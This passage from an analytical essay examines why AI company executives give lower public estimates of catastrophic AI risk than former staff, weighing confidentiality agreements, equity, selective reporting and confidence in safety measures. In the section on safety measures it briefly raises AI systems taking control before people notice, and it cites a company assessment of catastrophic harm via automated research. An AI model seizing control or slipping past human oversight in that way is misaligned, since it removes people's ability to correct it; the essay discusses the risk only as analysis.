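Confidentiality agreements may be part of why former staff so often give a number with few facts from inside the company to support it. Someone who can't describe an unreleased model or an internal argument can still give a percentage. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the 2024 accusations thin and suggested that such agreements might be the reason.

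Equity may have influenced loyalties as well as speech. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless he came back. Platformer observes that their shares could be worth millions if the company continued as an ordinary startup. Kokotajlo thinks incentives influence what people sincerely believe. He told Goldman that the majority and its incentives determine what counts as a reasonable view inside a company, so it is no surprise when staff conclude that humanity would benefit if their own company won the race. If he is right, an executive could sincerely give a "very low" estimate that the job had encouraged.

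Any fear of speaking seems to have weakened by 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic were among the signers of that July's open letter on slowing AI development. They signed the request even though it could slow an industry in which they have large stakes.

### Coxon's claim about private views

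Coxon has made the most direct claim that executives understate their fear, saying that many of them express it in private but play it down in the press (The Washington Times, 2026). If he is right, the real gap between executives and former staff could be small, despite what "very low" and "not zero" suggest.

Coxon could have heard such remarks, at least at OpenAI, where he spent most of his three years in the industry. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, but critics say six weeks, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. There is no evidence that he knew what Google DeepMind's executives say in private.

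paddo argues that the replies from Anthropic's staff turned one man's accusation into something closer to an official admission. Hubinger said Coxon was correct, and Joe Benton, a safety researcher at the company, called his account "broadly accurate". On whether people at Anthropic take extinction seriously, that is strong support. But none of the reported replies identifies an executive who says one thing to journalists and another to colleagues, and no serving executive at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has confirmed it.

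The companies have not answered the claim directly. IBTimes Australia reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. According to paddo, however, Anthropic told CBS News that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* quotes Amodei as saying on CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he was talking about how fast the industry is moving.

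The claim about executives' private views is untested, because nobody has published the private remarks or compared executives' anonymous estimates with their public ones. Even a recording of an executive sounding frightened would not show how far their private estimate differs from their public one, since people can fear something they think has a 2 percent chance of happening.

### Publicity and new careers

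Former staff can benefit from giving a high figure. A former researcher who gives talks or raises money for a nonprofit needs the public to take the danger seriously, and "70 percent" makes a better headline than "7 percent". Kokotajlo's forecasting group and Irving's nonprofit would presumably struggle to find donors if the two men thought a catastrophe was very unlikely. But people who already think a catastrophe is likely have an obvious reason to choose such work, so the high estimate may have come before the career.

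The attention a resignation gets depends little on whether the person gives a probability of catastrophe. Coxon's announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. Leike's, in May 2024, drew 6.1 million, and about a million people saw the one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". None of the three gave his own probability in the announcements as reported. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference in reach to timing, because Americans had turned against data centers during 2026 and were more willing to listen to bad news about AI.

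Coxon gave up money by leaving two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, the other company he accused, so a public backlash could cost him more. Stanciuc reports that he also said he was leaving the industry. Skeptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. This shows that he planned the publicity, as paddo accepts, but someone with a sincere warning would also want people to hear it.

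Serving staff are also suspected of self-interest. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's figure for a blunder or for deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. So critics cite upcoming share sales both as a reason for insiders to play the danger down and as a reason to play it up. Unless we know which effect is stronger, we can infer little from a share sale about whether a given figure is too high or too low.

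### Whose figures reach the public

Part of the difference may come from which estimates reporters publish. Reporters question executives because of their jobs, so they tend to publish an executive's answer even when it is unremarkable. A former researcher usually has to do or say something striking to get coverage. Someone who left OpenAI for a better salary and puts the risk at 2 percent is unlikely to announce that estimate or find a journalist who wants to report it.

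The NZ Herald's article on the 2024 letter names five former OpenAI employees who signed, but gives a probability for only one of them, Kokotajlo, at 70 percent. The group's average would be 70 percent if the other four all agreed with him, but 18 percent if each of them had said 5 percent. Readers can't tell from his figure alone which is closer to the group's actual average.

Selective reporting would add to the effect of selective leaving. Suppose that, in the earlier example, newspapers quote six of the 12 leavers who say 50 percent and only one of the seven who say 10 percent. The average published estimate would be 44 percent, compared with 35 percent for everyone who left and 19 percent for those who stayed.

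Axios' *What if they're right?* found at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. That is too many to dismiss as eccentrics, but the count can't show whether alarm is typical of former staff, because the article doesn't say how many people left the same companies without such concerns.

Repetition can make a figure seem better supported than it is. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. The theory applies to both true and false claims, so Coxon's large audience is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma.

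### Confidence in safety measures

Executives may sincerely expect their precautions to work. They know what their companies plan to do, they can order a delay, and they may trust their own promises more than their former employees do. In 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson described the company's products as "the most capable and safest AI systems", and its executives may well believe that.

Two people could agree completely about the technology and still give very different figures because they disagree about how people will behave. Suppose both think a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance if companies develop AI carefully and a 50 percent chance if they don't. An executive who is 90 percent sure that companies will be careful would put the overall risk at 9.5 percent. A former researcher who thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that they will be careful would put it at 41 percent.

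Some executives seem to expect people to respond as the danger grows. Pichai, for example, has argued that humanity becomes more likely to rally against the risk as it rises, Axios reports. If so, even a frightening technology may carry a modest overall risk. This argument is reasonable for dangers that build up slowly and visibly, but much less reassuring if AI systems could take control before most people notice anything wrong.

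Former staff sometimes cite their own experience to dispute such confidence. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review new models before release, but that the board and OpenAI's other safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. His main example was a 2022 test of Microsoft's search engine in India, which he said went ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft replied that the test had not used any OpenAI model. The episode supports his broader complaint only if his account is accurate.

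Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners eventually. He and an executive could therefore agree that the company's record was excellent and still disagree about the next few years. IBTimes Australia reported that Anthropic's August assessment described the risk of highly capable AI leading to catastrophic harm through automated research as low, but that the company said it was less confident of this than before.

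### Doubts about any number

An executive might decline to give a percentage because none can be justified. Amodei used to give percentages, but International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that in September 2026 he told CNN a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". He argued that the outcome depends on choices, and that the chance of disaster is very low if the industry takes the right path but could be higher than 10 percent if it takes the wrong one. He also saw danger in moving too slowly, because the wrong people might end up in charge of the technology.

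Amodei has a point, since people who hear "10 percent" may conclude that nothing they do will change it. But anyone who divides the future into paths still has to estimate how likely and how dangerous each one is, and those estimates determine an overall probability. Amodei gave no percentage for either path, so his new answer is harder to compare with other people's than his old one was. He also changed his approach shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale, and an outsider can't tell whether the sale influenced him.

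People who doubt that a precise figure is possible can still give an estimate. Christiano shares many of these doubts, but in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* he gives percentages to communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is. He says they don't come from a model.

Readers can partly judge whether an executive's refusal to give a figure is sincere by checking it against the executive's other statements. An executive who believes that nobody can estimate the risk should not call it small either. Ibrahim is consistent, since she would say only that the risk is "not zero". Altman is less consistent, because he called it "very low", which is a vague estimate.

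### The same person before and after leaving

If working at a lab discourages people from giving high figures, or leaving rewards exaggeration, a person's figure should rise after they leave. Kokotajlo gave 70 percent in 2023, while he worked at OpenAI, and the same figure in 2024 and 2026. In his case, that counts against both explanations and fits the idea that people with high figures are more likely to leave.

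But Kokotajlo is a poor guide to how other employees behave. He was willing to give up most of his wealth rather than sign a promise of silence, so he may be among the people least restrained by a job. A colleague who shared his beliefs and had a mortgage might have kept those beliefs private in 2023, and might still be doing so.

Leike can't be tested in the same way because his resignation posts, as reported, included no new figure to compare with the range of 10 to 90 percent he accepted while at OpenAI. That range is so wide that his estimate could have moved from 20 to 80 percent without leaving it. His criticism of the company became public when he left and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He may have finally felt free to say so, or conditions may have become worse.

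Unlike former staff, Altman can be compared before and after he became an executive, which gives a rough test of whether running a company changes what people say about the danger. In a blog post in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By July 2026 he was calling the chance of extinction "very low". He could have softened his language because running a company restrains people, or because he came to believe in his company's safety work. The two remarks also don't strictly conflict, because the greatest of several threats may still be improbable.

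### Former OpenAI staff who run a rival

Leaving OpenAI is not enough to produce a high figure. Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann both left to co-found Anthropic, and their estimates are well below Kokotajlo's 70 percent. Amodei has given 25 percent for things going "really, really badly", which is lower than Kokotajlo's figure even though it covers much more than extinction. Axios has also reported Amodei's range as 10 to 25 percent. Mann has given 0 to 10 percent.

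Their figures weaken any explanation based only on leaving OpenAI, such as freedom from its management, but do not explain why the two men are less worried than Kokotajlo. They own a competing company, so they may feel the same commercial pressure as Altman. They may trust Anthropic's precautions because they designed many of them. Or they may have founded an AI company because they already thought the risk was manageable, in which case selection explains both their low figures and Kokotajlo's high one.

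Amodei's 25 percent is also evidence against the claim that chief executives can't risk alarming people. He gave the figure to a journalist while running a company that depended on investors. Anthropic may be an exception, since it has long presented itself as the more cautious company and a frank warning suits that image. Amodei and Mann shouldn't count as two independent cases, because they left the same employer for the same company and probably influenced each other.

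### A director with high figures

Christiano's statements since he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board show that someone with authority at OpenAI can still give alarming figures. They also count against the simplest selection argument, that worried people stay away from AI companies. He wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". Wilkins objects that serving on the board undermines Christiano's warnings, and asks why researchers who believe such things don't spend their time "ripping the wires out of the walls". But someone who expects others to build the technology anyway could sensibly prefer to oversee them.

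He differs from an executive in several relevant ways. He says he holds no OpenAI equity, so he lacks a financial stake that might restrain a manager. He helps oversee the company but doesn't run it, and the OpenAI Foundation chose him knowing his views. His career also doesn't depend on OpenAI alone, because he remains a senior technical adviser at a US government center for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI. His example therefore doesn't show whether equity and day-to-day management keep others quiet.

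Christiano's seat on the board may have restrained him a little. One commenter below his September statement wrote that he had softened its tone because he was now a director. Another agreed this was possible but found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing, perhaps because he thought the danger had come closer. In November, after two months on the board, he gave higher figures for the coming year than he had when he joined. If the role was making him more cautious in public, his growing worry outweighed that caution.

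The three tests rest on six people, all of whom have worked at OpenAI. Two of them, Leike and Altman, gave nothing precise enough to show whether their estimates changed. There is no comparable case from Google DeepMind, because none of its former researchers in this comparison has a published figure from their time there. Turner's figures all describe his views before he joined or after he left.
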